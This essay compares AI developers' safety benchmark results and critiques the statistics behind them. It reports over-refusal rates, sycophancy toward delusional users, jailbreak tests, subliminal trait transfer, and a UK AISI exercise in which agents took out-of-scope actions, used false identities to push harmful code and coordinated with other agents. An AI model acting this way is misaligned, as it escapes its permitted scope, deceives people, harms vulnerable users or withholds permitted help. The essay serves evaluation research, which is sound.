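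HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages five tests, including one for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and one for over-refusal (declining harmless requests). AIR-Bench, also on Stanford's site, gives a model 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies and measures how often it properly refuses. TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, combines six tests, including one for lying under pressure and one for answering hazardous virology questions.

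| Developer and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
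| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The index also covers Meta, but no scores were available for its Muse Spark model, which is no evidence about Muse Spark either way.

Mistral's model is last in every column. Alibaba's leads on HELM Safety, Z.ai's on AIR-Bench and Anthropic's on the other two. Some of these leads are small. Z.ai's model is one point ahead of OpenAI's on AIR-Bench, where each model was given 5,694 requests, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly that size. On TrustLLM, seven of the eight models are within five points of each other.

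A bigger problem appears in BBQ, one of the five tests averaged into the HELM Safety score. It consists of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, and a program checks for an exact match with the right answer. With three options per question, guessing would score about 0.33, but Gemini scored 0.00 and Mistral's model 0.14. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often answered in a form the program didn't accept, although prejudice could account for part of Mistral's result.

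Google's average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four tests, so it seems to exclude the zero. Including the zero would lower Google's average to 0.70, just above Mistral's. Leaving BBQ out for every developer would raise Mistral to about 0.81 and lower Z.ai to about 0.77, putting Z.ai last. Mistral therefore ranks last on HELM Safety only if BBQ, a doubtful test, is counted.

Mistral's last place on AIR-Bench is much firmer. Its model scored 0.40, while the next lowest score was 0.77, and it was also last in each of the four risk categories. The same table has another oddity. Google's average is 0.77, but its four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than every score that goes into it. If the category scores are right, Google's model did better than xAI's, and the table is wrong to show them tied.

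Z.ai's first place on AIR-Bench needs to be checked for over-refusal, because a model should refuse every AIR-Bench request and could get full marks by refusing everything. On XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model stays helpful while refusing harmful requests, Z.ai's model scored 0.46, far below the next lowest score of 0.75. That looks like over-refusal, but over-refusal can't fully explain the model's results, because the model also had the lowest score, 0.81, on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests on which refusing everything would earn full marks.

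HELM Safety also offers a small check on whether developers benefit from tests that carry their name, because one of its five tests uses attacks that people had earlier tried on Anthropic's models. Claude scored 0.94 on that test, lower than the models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Llama model were the two judges for most of HELM Safety, so the benchmark could still favour OpenAI in a way that isn't visible in the averages.

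Anthropic's two first places each depend heavily on one test. Its lead on TrustLLM comes from the ethics score, without which Alibaba would match it. OpenAI's model did better than Anthropic's on three of the six CAIS tests, including the one on lying under pressure. Most of the gap between their averages comes from the virology questions, on which Claude scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0. The index calls this figure a refusal rate but treats lower as better, so it is presumably the share of questions the model answered. Without virology, Anthropic would average 33.3 and OpenAI 33.9.

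Claude's result on virology still matters, because someone worried about biological weapons may care about little else. Grok was almost as cautious as Claude, at 43.9, while five of the other models scored 98 or more. Grok also did by far the best on a test of needless harm in text-based adventure games, but it was among the worst at resisting attacks on agents. An average doesn't show which of these results matters to a hospital, a software company or a parent. Alibaba's CAIS average also leaves out the agent test, on which most of the models did badly, so it probably makes Alibaba look better than it should.

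A developer's grade depends on more than its model's test results. Google's and xAI's models tie on three of the four averages, and xAI's does better on the fourth. Yet the seven experts on the institute's review panel gave Google a C and xAI an F for "current harms". The benchmarks supply only four of the nine indicators in that grade. Others include user privacy, military use and the company's record of serious incidents, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give them.

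Reviewers criticised xAI for the reported mass generation of sexualised images, including images of minors. They also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots connected with Google led to deaths, but judged Google less harshly overall. A judgment about harm should include real incidents, but which incidents come to light depends partly on how many people use a product and how much publicity the incidents get. xAI's F does not prove that Grok failed a safety test.

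### Two studies that reverse the order

Two studies gave nearly opposite results for Grok and Llama. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked them last of six models. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that Grok-3 and Llama 4 gave the largest shares of safe answers among ten models. The table shows the four developers that are easiest to compare.

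| Developer | ADL score out of 100 | Model in IndicSafe | Safe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 27% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI | 57 | GPT-4o mini | 59% | 16% | 20.7% |
| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | 79% | 12% | 5.3% |
| xAI | 21 | Grok-3 | 84% | 12% | 1.0% |

The main difference is the task. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025, in which researchers tried to imitate average users rather than people with bad intentions. They used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, images and documents to summarise. To do well, a model had to recognise a hateful or false idea and argue against it. The models did worst on summaries, where some supplied arguments for a conspiracy theory without indicating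 that it was harmful.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri asked models single questions about topics such as caste, religion, health and Indian politics. They wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into twelve South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, so many of a model's safe answers could be helpful replies to harmless questions. A model that answers factual questions well but summarises a hateful pamphlet without comment could do well in this study and badly in ADL's.

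The model versions differ as well. ADL's announcement names only model families, such as Grok and Llama, and ADL says repeating the test might give different results because the models keep changing. IndicSafe tested Grok-3 and Llama 4 through a programming interface. It represented OpenAI with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, so its results are a poor guide to OpenAI's best models.

The same model can get different results in different languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. Models tended to do better in Hindi and Marathi than in languages with less digital text, such as Odia. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the researchers capped each answer at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some models need more tokens for the same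 sentence in some scripts, so the cap would cut their answers off sooner. The judge labelled at least one unfinished answer in Kannada as ambiguous.

The scoring rule explains much of the apparent reversal between Claude and Llama. IndicSafe's headline figure is the share of safe answers, and it counts refusals separately. Claude refused more than twice as often as Llama 4, so its share of safe answers was smaller. But only 2.6% of Claude's answers were unsafe, about half of Llama 4's 5.3%. The judge's instructions also said that a safe answer may include an appropriate refusal, so the judge could have counted many of Claude's refusals as safe under a different reading of the rule.

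Grok's reversal doesn't depend on that choice, because Grok-3 had both the most safe answers and the fewest unsafe ones. But the gaps between Grok, Claude and Llama on unsafe answers are small compared with the judge's error rate. When the researchers checked 400 answers by hand, they found that the judge, GPT-4o, had labelled 33 unsafe answers (8.25% of the 400) as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. That 8.25% is higher than the unsafe rate of any of the three models. GPT-4o showed no obvious bias towards OpenAI, since it labelled a fifth of GPT-4o mini's answers unsafe, but ruling out bias would require a separate error rate for each model.

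ADL's scores have a different weakness, which is that people disagree about some of the right answers. One of its three categories covers hostility to Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state in Israel. Fortune's *Campus antisemitism really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026) explains that ADL regards vilifying Zionism as a form of antisemitism, while some Jews criticize Zionism and ADL. Someone who rejects ADL's view could still use its results on Holocaust denial or on claims that Jews control the banks, but would need scores for each category instead of the total.

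The full ranking in Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives DeepSeek 50 points and Gemini 49. Those two are nearly tied, but the 59-point gap between Claude and Grok is too large to be due to chance in a test of that size. The scores measure how well the models spotted and answered ideas that ADL considers harmful.

Test results can also be included in incident counts. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry cites harms already done, such as deepfake images, but is mainly about ADL's test. An analyst who used both the ADL ranking and the monitor as evidence against xAI would count some of the same evidence twice.

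### Counting actions, runs and models

Tests of agents also raise the question of what to count as one failure. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case that raised this question. AISI had given agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

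AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. None of the agents broke out of their isolated environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported.

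It would be easy to turn this into a claim that Claude is 8.5 times as dangerous as GPT (17 / 2). But Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol had 35, and Sol's two actions came from a single run. That leaves nine runs with unsanctioned actions for Mythos 5 and one for Sol:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one such action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
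| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions because actions within a run depend on each other. An agent that invents a false identity will probably use it more than once, and an investigator could count this as one action or five. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours, most of which came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

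The gap between 21% and 3% is still large. If the two models were equally likely to do this and all runs were independent, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about a 2% chance of a split at least as unlikely as this one. But the runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind. If, hypothetically, Mythos 5's nine runs amounted to only four independent cases, the 2% would become about 37%.

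The test conditions may also have differed between models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, so a model with more of these faulty runs would look worse. The mistake can't explain every violation, since some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

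The absence of such actions by the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with no such action in nine independent runs could still have a true rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. They may also have lacked the skill to attempt anything similar. The report supports only the narrow conclusion that Mythos 5 can behave this way without being told to deceive anyone, and probably did so more readily than Sol in this exercise. Because the filters were off and the internet was open, the results can't show how often customers of either company would see such behaviour.

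### Which differences survive a change of test

Mistral's weakness at refusing harmful requests is the best-supported finding. Its main model is far behind on AIR-Bench, last on HELM Safety's jailbreak test at 0.47, and last on TrustLLM's safety section at 0.50, where every other model scored at least 0.62. These tests use different questions, and none of these results depends on the doubtful stereotype scores. In IndicSafe, a much smaller and older Mistral model gave unsafe answers 45.5% of the time. However, the weakness is specific to refusing, since Mistral had the second-highest truthfulness score on TrustLLM.

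Claude also did well across several different tasks and judges. Claude models came first in ADL's chats and in Jia and colleagues' agent scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-lowest share of unsafe answers in IndicSafe. The exception is AISI's exercise, which used a different Claude model under unusual conditions. It therefore doesn't invalidate the other results, but it does show that Claude isn't the safest model at everything. OpenAI's main models were also consistently near the top of the index and came second in ADL's ranking, and whether OpenAI or Anthropic does better varies from test to test.

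These results don't support any general claim about Grok. It ranked last in ADL's test, first in IndicSafe and in the middle of the index, and it was among the best on some CAIS tests and among the worst on others. A defensible claim would have to be limited to a specific task, such as recognising and countering antisemitic ideas in late 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen models show that a model's family can be a poor guide to its safety. Qwen3.6 Max, a 2026 model, has the highest HELM Safety score of the eight developers. In IndicSafe, the small Qwen1.5-7B had the worst result of the ten models, with 49.5% of its answers unsafe and fewer than 5% safe. The two models differ in age, size and whether outsiders can download them, and any of these differences could matter more than which company made them.

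## Separating the developer from the age, size and openness of its models

To separate a developer's influence on failure rates from the influence of its models' age, size and openness, an analyst needs dozens of models from several developers and a regression. The regression estimates how much of the difference in failure rates is associated with each of these characteristics and how much with the developer after accounting for them.

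### The parts of the regression

For a set of models that have all taken the same test, the regression is

violation rate = baseline + (a × size) + (b × release date) + family term + residual

The baseline is the expected violation rate for a model of average size and age. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Analysts use the logarithm of this number, so that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters counts as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. The numbers a and b are the changes in the violation rate that go with a larger or newer model.

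The family term is the same for every model in a family, such as Llama or Qwen. It measures how far the family lies above or below the rate that size and release date predict, so a developer effect would appear in this term. The residual is the remaining difference for each individual model.

The usual version of this method, a mixed-effects model, assumes that the family terms scatter around zero and estimates how widely they do so. The result is often given as an intraclass correlation (ICC):

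ICC = family variance / (family variance + residual variance)

Suppose the family terms have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the residuals 15. The variances are then 0.10² = 0.010 and 0.15² = 0.0225, so the ICC, the share of the variation left unexplained by size and date that lies between families, would be about 0.31. If the ICC were 0, someone who knew a model's size and date would learn nothing more from its family name.

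### Seventy-two models in charge of a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) fitted this regression to results from a test of models controlling a simulated hospital robot. In each trial, the model received a description of a patient room, a list of the robot's eleven skills and one harmful instruction. It could refuse or reply with a plan of action. The 270 instructions included pushing a patient out of bed, ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medication. A response counted as a violation if GPT-5.4, which belongs to one of the tested model families, judged that it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

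The 72 models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between families. The last column gives the standard deviation, the typical distance of a family's models from the family average.

| Family | Developer | Weights | Mean violation rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 13.5% | 5.9 points |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | 28.0% | 8.0 points |
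| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | 36.9% | 21.1 points |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Open | 63.4% | 18.9 points |
| Gemma | Google | Open | 64.4% | 25.3 points |
| Llama | Meta | Open | 80.7% | 11.1 points |

The regression covers only 45 open-weight models, because developers rarely publish the size of closed ones. The baseline violation rate was 69.2%. The rate was 10.5 points lower for a model one standard deviation larger than average, and 13.0 points lower for a model one standard deviation newer. The predicted rate is therefore about 93% for a model one standard deviation smaller and older than average, and about 46% for a model one standard deviation larger and newer.

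Once size and date were in the regression, the estimated family variance was zero and the ICC was below 0.001. A second analysis, of all 12,150 individual responses, gave the same result. On this evidence, Llama's average is poor because its models are older or smaller than their rivals, and nothing else about Meta is needed to explain it.

That conclusion covers only the open-weight families, which differed fairly little before any adjustment. A rough calculation from the table, weighting each family equally, gives an unadjusted ICC of about 0.7 for all six families but only about 0.15 for Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Most of the fall from 0.7 to zero therefore comes from leaving out Claude, Gemini and GPT. The regression can't show whether size and date would also explain the gap between Claude and GPT.

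Four families are also very few for estimating a variance. They must be Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Microsoft's Phi, since the analysis dropped families with a single member and DeepSeek had only one model in the test. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much noise and four equal-sized families, a study would still estimate the variance as exactly zero about a quarter of the time if the true family terms had a typical spread of 5 points, and about 8% of the time if the spread were 10 points. The result, which Nakao and Takemoto call suggestive, is decent evidence against large differences among these four families but weak evidence against moderate ones.

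The data also can't separate the effect of Llama's age from that of Meta's safety practices. The tested models came out between January 2024 and April 2026, but Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 all date from 2024. Without a recent Llama model, the regression uses the other families to estimate how much newer models improve, on the assumption that Meta's would have improved as much. Nakao and Takemoto observed that even Llama models with 70 billion parameters had high violation rates, and suggested that training data and safety training might matter more than size. Those high rates are hard to reconcile with a family term of zero unless the models' age fully explains them.

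A model family's name can also cover work by several organisations. The test included 14 medical models that other groups, or in two cases Google, had made by training an existing model further. The 17 models counted as Llama probably include many of these, because Meta released few text models in these three series. Medical training lowered the violation rate in seven of the 14 cases. UltraMedical's versions of Llama were safer than the originals, while the OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 versions were less safe. Someone judging Meta would want to leave out all of these versions.

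### One old model and the average for GPT

The closed families need simpler checks. OpenAI's average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model with a violation rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open-weight models. The study has 26 closed models from three companies, and seven are Claude and seven Gemini, which leaves twelve for GPT. Removing GPT-3.5 Turbo gives

(12 × 36.9 − 93.3) / 11 ≈ 31.8%

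GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore adds about five points to OpenAI's average. It also accounts for much of the family's apparent inconsistency, since the standard deviation drops from 21 points to about 12 without it. Excluding it also shrinks the gap between GPT and Gemini from 9 points to 4, so a ranking of the two would depend heavily on whether it belongs in the comparison. It belongs there for a programmer whose software still runs on it, but not for someone choosing between current models.

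Age is a less likely explanation for the gap between Claude and Gemini, because the Claude models (4 to 4.6) and the Gemini models (2.5 to 3.1) cover much the same period. Their averages differ by 14.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 23 points. That interval treats the models as independent, but models from one company share data and methods, so the true uncertainty is larger. Size can't be ruled out as a factor, because neither company publishes it.

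Over-refusal complicates comparisons within each family. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one and found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of these, while the average model refused 11.9%. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more of the harmless instructions (a rank correlation of −0.89). Some of Claude's improvement over time may therefore come from greater caution about everything. Such caution doesn't obviously explain Claude's lead over Google, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 34.4%.

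### Whether families hold together on other tests

If the developer affects safety, models from one company should also get similar results on other tests. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested models from ten companies in May and June 2025, using prompts on ten topics, such as self-harm, privacy and illegal activities. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the testing tool. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave safe answers 86.2% of the time and Cohere's Command R 52.4%.

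An overall test suggested that the 20 models differed by more than chance (p = 0.04). But after a correction for comparing all 190 pairs, no two models differed significantly, not even the best and the worst. This is because Contreras compared only ten scores per model, one for each topic, and scores varied widely between topics. The average model was safe on 95.7% of misinformation prompts and 24.3% of privacy prompts.

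The analysis treated this variation as noise, although every model faced the same topics. Removing it, which Contreras's published figures make possible, raises the ratio of variation between models to leftover variation from 1.68 to about 6.4. A gap of more than about 21 points between two models would then still be significant after the correction. The lack of significant differences between pairs of models therefore results from the method and is poor evidence that the models are equally safe.

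The same scores show strong clustering by company. The top twelve places went to models from five developers, none of which had a model further down:

| Developer | Safe answers, by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86.2%, 86.0% |
| OpenAI | 85.5%, 85.3%, 83.1% |
| Amazon | 85.6%, 78.8%, 77.4% |
| Google | 78.5%, 75.5% |
| Mistral | 70.3%, 69.7% |

About 88% of the variation among these twelve models lies between developers. Sorting twelve models into five groups would put about 36% there by chance, even if developers made no difference. Size seems to matter little in this test, since GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, which came out on the same day, scored 85.5% and 85.3%. This evidence for a developer effect is stronger than the hospital study's evidence against one, although it comes from a single set of prompts in mid-2025.

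Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) also concluded in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that behaviour varies less within model families than between them. They tested 21 open-weight models and compared successive generations of Llama and Qwen on prompts containing hate speech. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal stayed fairly high, at 6.6% and 8.6%, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models refused few harmless requests in any generation.

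The statistical evidence is weak. The p-values were 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful answers, so differences this large would arise fairly often by chance between families that were alike. The published figures are consistent with a comparison of six models, three from each family. They correspond to ICCs of about 0.6 for over-refusal and 0.45 for harmful answers, but with only two families, the true values could be almost anything.

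Comparing two similar models gives a clearer sign that a company's training choices matter. DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter R1 model by further training a math version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On a benchmark of borderline and harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5 of the same size did so for 0.16%. The two models have the same design and size, so most of the gap probably comes from their later training, though their starting points weren't identical.

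A model family that does well on one safety test can also do badly on another that involves a different task. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of the harmful requests on that benchmark, but every Llama model in the hospital test had a violation rate above 60%. Nakao and Takemoto point to earlier research in which models refused less reliably when they had to answer with structured commands instead of ordinary sentences. A developer may have given its models good safety training for conversation but very little for controlling a robot.

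### Everyday tasks and a weaker developer effect

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each model ran in five harnesses, except one DeepSeek model that ran in four. A separate set of rules covered safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. Agents broke at least one safety rule in 15.7% of the 53,100 runs.

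The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures between combinations of model and harness, and the choice of harness for only 4.7%. This shows that models differ, but a difference between models is not yet a difference between developers. Sorting the results by company shows how much the models of each one have in common:

| Developer | Models | Runs that broke a safety rule | Same, among runs with fully correct work |
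|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 9.4%, 9.7%, 20.6% | 6.5%, 7.1%, 7.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 12.2%, 16.2%, 16.8% | 6.8%, 14.2%, 12.4% |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder 1.0 | 14.4%, 13.8% | 7.1%, 9.0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, V4 Pro | 16.3%, 24.4% | 11.7%, 20.7% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 20.6% | 13.8% |

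Differences between developers account for about 42% of the variation across all runs, but chance alone would produce about 45%, so these figures give no sign of a developer effect. OpenAI has both the safest model, Astra, and one of the least safe, Luna. Luna's input costs a hundredth of Astra's, and price may be a rough guide to model size where developers don't publish the size.

Some of these failures reflect weak ability more than risky behaviour. In the tasks chosen for release, the rule that agents broke most often required a plan for a child's school pickup, and an agent that never mentioned the pickup also broke it. Runs that saved no files also counted as unsafe. Such runs made up about 13% of Gemini 4 Carbon's runs in two of the harnesses, and excluding them lowers its failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

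The last column of the table largely removes this problem by counting only runs in which the agent did everything else correctly. OpenAI's three models then come within 1.4 points of each other, and the share of variation that lies between developers rises to about 65%. With only twelve models, this could be chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because Luna completed few tasks correctly and those were probably the easier ones.

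Contreras's scores cluster by company and those of Koc and colleagues don't, possibly because companies can train a whole model family to refuse the same kinds of request, while noticing a forgotten school pickup takes skill that small models lack. This is only a guess, since the two sets of tests are also more than a year apart and used different models, judges and companies.

### Confounders and company choices

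The right adjustments depend on what someone wants to know about a company. A confounder is an outside factor that affects the failure rate and differs between companies, such as the industry's general knowledge at the time. If a company entered the market in 2026, all its models would benefit from methods that nobody had in 2024. Comparing them with an older company's lifetime average would give the newcomer credit for everyone's progress, so it makes sense to adjust for the date.

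But release dates, size and openness are partly company decisions. OpenAI decides how long customers can keep using an old model. Alibaba decides to offer small models that run on a laptop, and Meta decided to let anyone download and alter Llama. If these decisions lead to more failures, adjusting for them removes part of the company's effect on safety from the comparison.

Suppose company P sells only small models, with a violation rate of 60%, and company Q sells only large ones, with a rate of 40%. If size explains the whole gap, the family term is zero for both companies. But a hospital that buys from P still gets a robot that obeys harmful instructions 50% more often than one from Q. The adjusted result shows whether anything about the company besides model size matters, but a hospital comparing the safety of the two companies' products needs the unadjusted gap of 20 points.

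Google's results in the hospital test show how much can depend on such decisions. Its closed Gemini models had an average violation rate of 28.0%, while its open-weight Gemma models averaged 64.4%. This 36-point gap within one company is larger than the gap between any two closed families. Size probably explains part of it, since Gemma models are generally small, and Google may also have put different amounts of safety work into the two lines. A single figure for Google would hide the gap, and a regression that adjusted for size and openness might remove it.

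What to adjust for depends on who is asking. A hospital should compare the models it could use. Nakao and Takemoto point out that privacy rules may stop it from sending patient records to an outside company. If so, it should compare only open-weight models. A researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic's training methods work better than Google's should adjust for size and date as far as possible.

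A regulator may need both the unadjusted and the adjusted figures. If Meta's models fail more often only because they are small and old, better safety training may do less good than withdrawing the oldest ones. The adjusted figure helps the regulator choose a remedy, but the company is still responsible, because it could have stopped offering those models or warned people about them.

The last column of the ShellBench table involves the same choice. Counting only runs with correct work helps show whether OpenAI's models share a habit of caution. But OpenAI chose to sell Luna, and a customer whose child is left waiting at school won't care whether the model was reckless or incompetent.

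### Whether a gap lasts from one generation to the next

A regression describes a set of models at one time. A gap caused by a company's practices should usually persist in its next models until the practices change. Chatbots' responses to delusional users are one way to test this, because several groups have run similar conversations with successive models.

The psychologist Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York led one of these studies, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), with colleagues there and at King's College London. They wrote a conversation in which a user becomes increasingly delusional, and gave it to five models at three lengths. People rated the answers for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well. The unsafe models tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer, but the safe ones intervened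 more strongly.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that the full conversation lasted 116 turns. When Lee described suicide as a way of transcending the world, Grok praised his clarity. Gemini treated his relatives as threats to his bond with the chatbot. Claude urged him to log off, and GPT-5.2 refused to write his family a letter setting out his delusions and offered a different one.

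Nicholls argued that if one company's models can stay safe through a long conversation, the failures of others result from engineering and alignment choices, not "a flaw in the technology". The case against blaming the technology is strong. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 all came out within about a month of each other in late 2025, so age can't explain why two did well and two did badly. The failure was avoidable, since companies with similar technology had avoided it.

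The claim about choices needs more support. The researchers saw what the models wrote but not how the companies trained them, so they couldn't tell which decision made the difference or whether it was deliberate. Model size could also have contributed. The study had only one Lee and only one model each from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

A later study, *SimAI* (2026), used the same scoring with 42 simulated users and again rated Claude Opus 4.5 safest and GPT-4o riskiest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between, so the result doesn't depend on Lee alone. But it tested the same model versions, so it doesn't show whether the ranking persists across versions.

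*DelusionEval* (2026) found the same order among the three companies in newer models. On all four of its measures of delusional behaviour, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored lower than Grok 4.20. On one measure, the three Claude models scored between 12 and 15, Gemini 32 and Grok 62. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four measures, so Google improved, but not to Claude's level. However, Opus 4.7 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of the measures of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

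A company can also leave the unsafe group, as OpenAI did. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) notes that the company withdrew one GPT-4o update in April 2025. By GPT-5.2, its results were among the best. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found an improvement at the intermediate step, ChatGPT-5, which reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did in 20-turn conversations through the ordinary chat interface. Results through the API were quite different, so the size of the improvement depends on how testers reach the model.

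Evidence from real users is less clear. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people. Users talked to GPT-4o in 81% of the chats and to GPT-5 in only 11.8%, too few to tell whether the newer model was safer. In some chats, GPT-5 still flattered users and encouraged delusions. The improvement in simulated conversations is real, but nobody has shown how much it reduced harm to real users.

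The best test of persistence would send the same script to several generations of models from every developer. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) comes close, sending a script of 30 daily messages to fifteen models. But eight were Claude models, three were GPT, three were Gemini and one was DeepSeek. The study can therefore show much more about Anthropic's consistency than about any other developer's, and it can't show whether DeepSeek is consistent because it tested only one DeepSeek model.

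Newer models can also be worse. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off, and Astra may have been more capable of such attacks. In ShellBench, by contrast, Astra had the lowest failure rate of the twelve models. Still, OpenAI's progress with delusional users was no guarantee that its next model would behave safely in a cybersecurity exercise.

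## Failures that developers share

A company can do worse than its peers on a test and still share most of its faults with them. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire some of the same suppliers. An analyst who misses a shared cause will count one problem several times and may look for carelessness in each company separately.

### How separate companies come to fail alike

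The most obvious thing developers share is their training method. Most ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the chatbot to produce answers the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that show a bad habit, every chatbot trained this way is likely to pick it up.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also found, in a set of human comparisons, that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. This is good evidence of a shared cause because it identifies a possible source of the flattery. Chatbots can still differ in how much they flatter users, as Claude and Gemini do with delusional users.

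Models can also pick up faults from one another. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, which is cheaper than paying people to write them, and the new model may copy mistakes along with skills. It can also copy traits that a reader wouldn't see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, trained only on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread the same way. But the effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so it is mainly a risk between companies that build on the same open-weight model.

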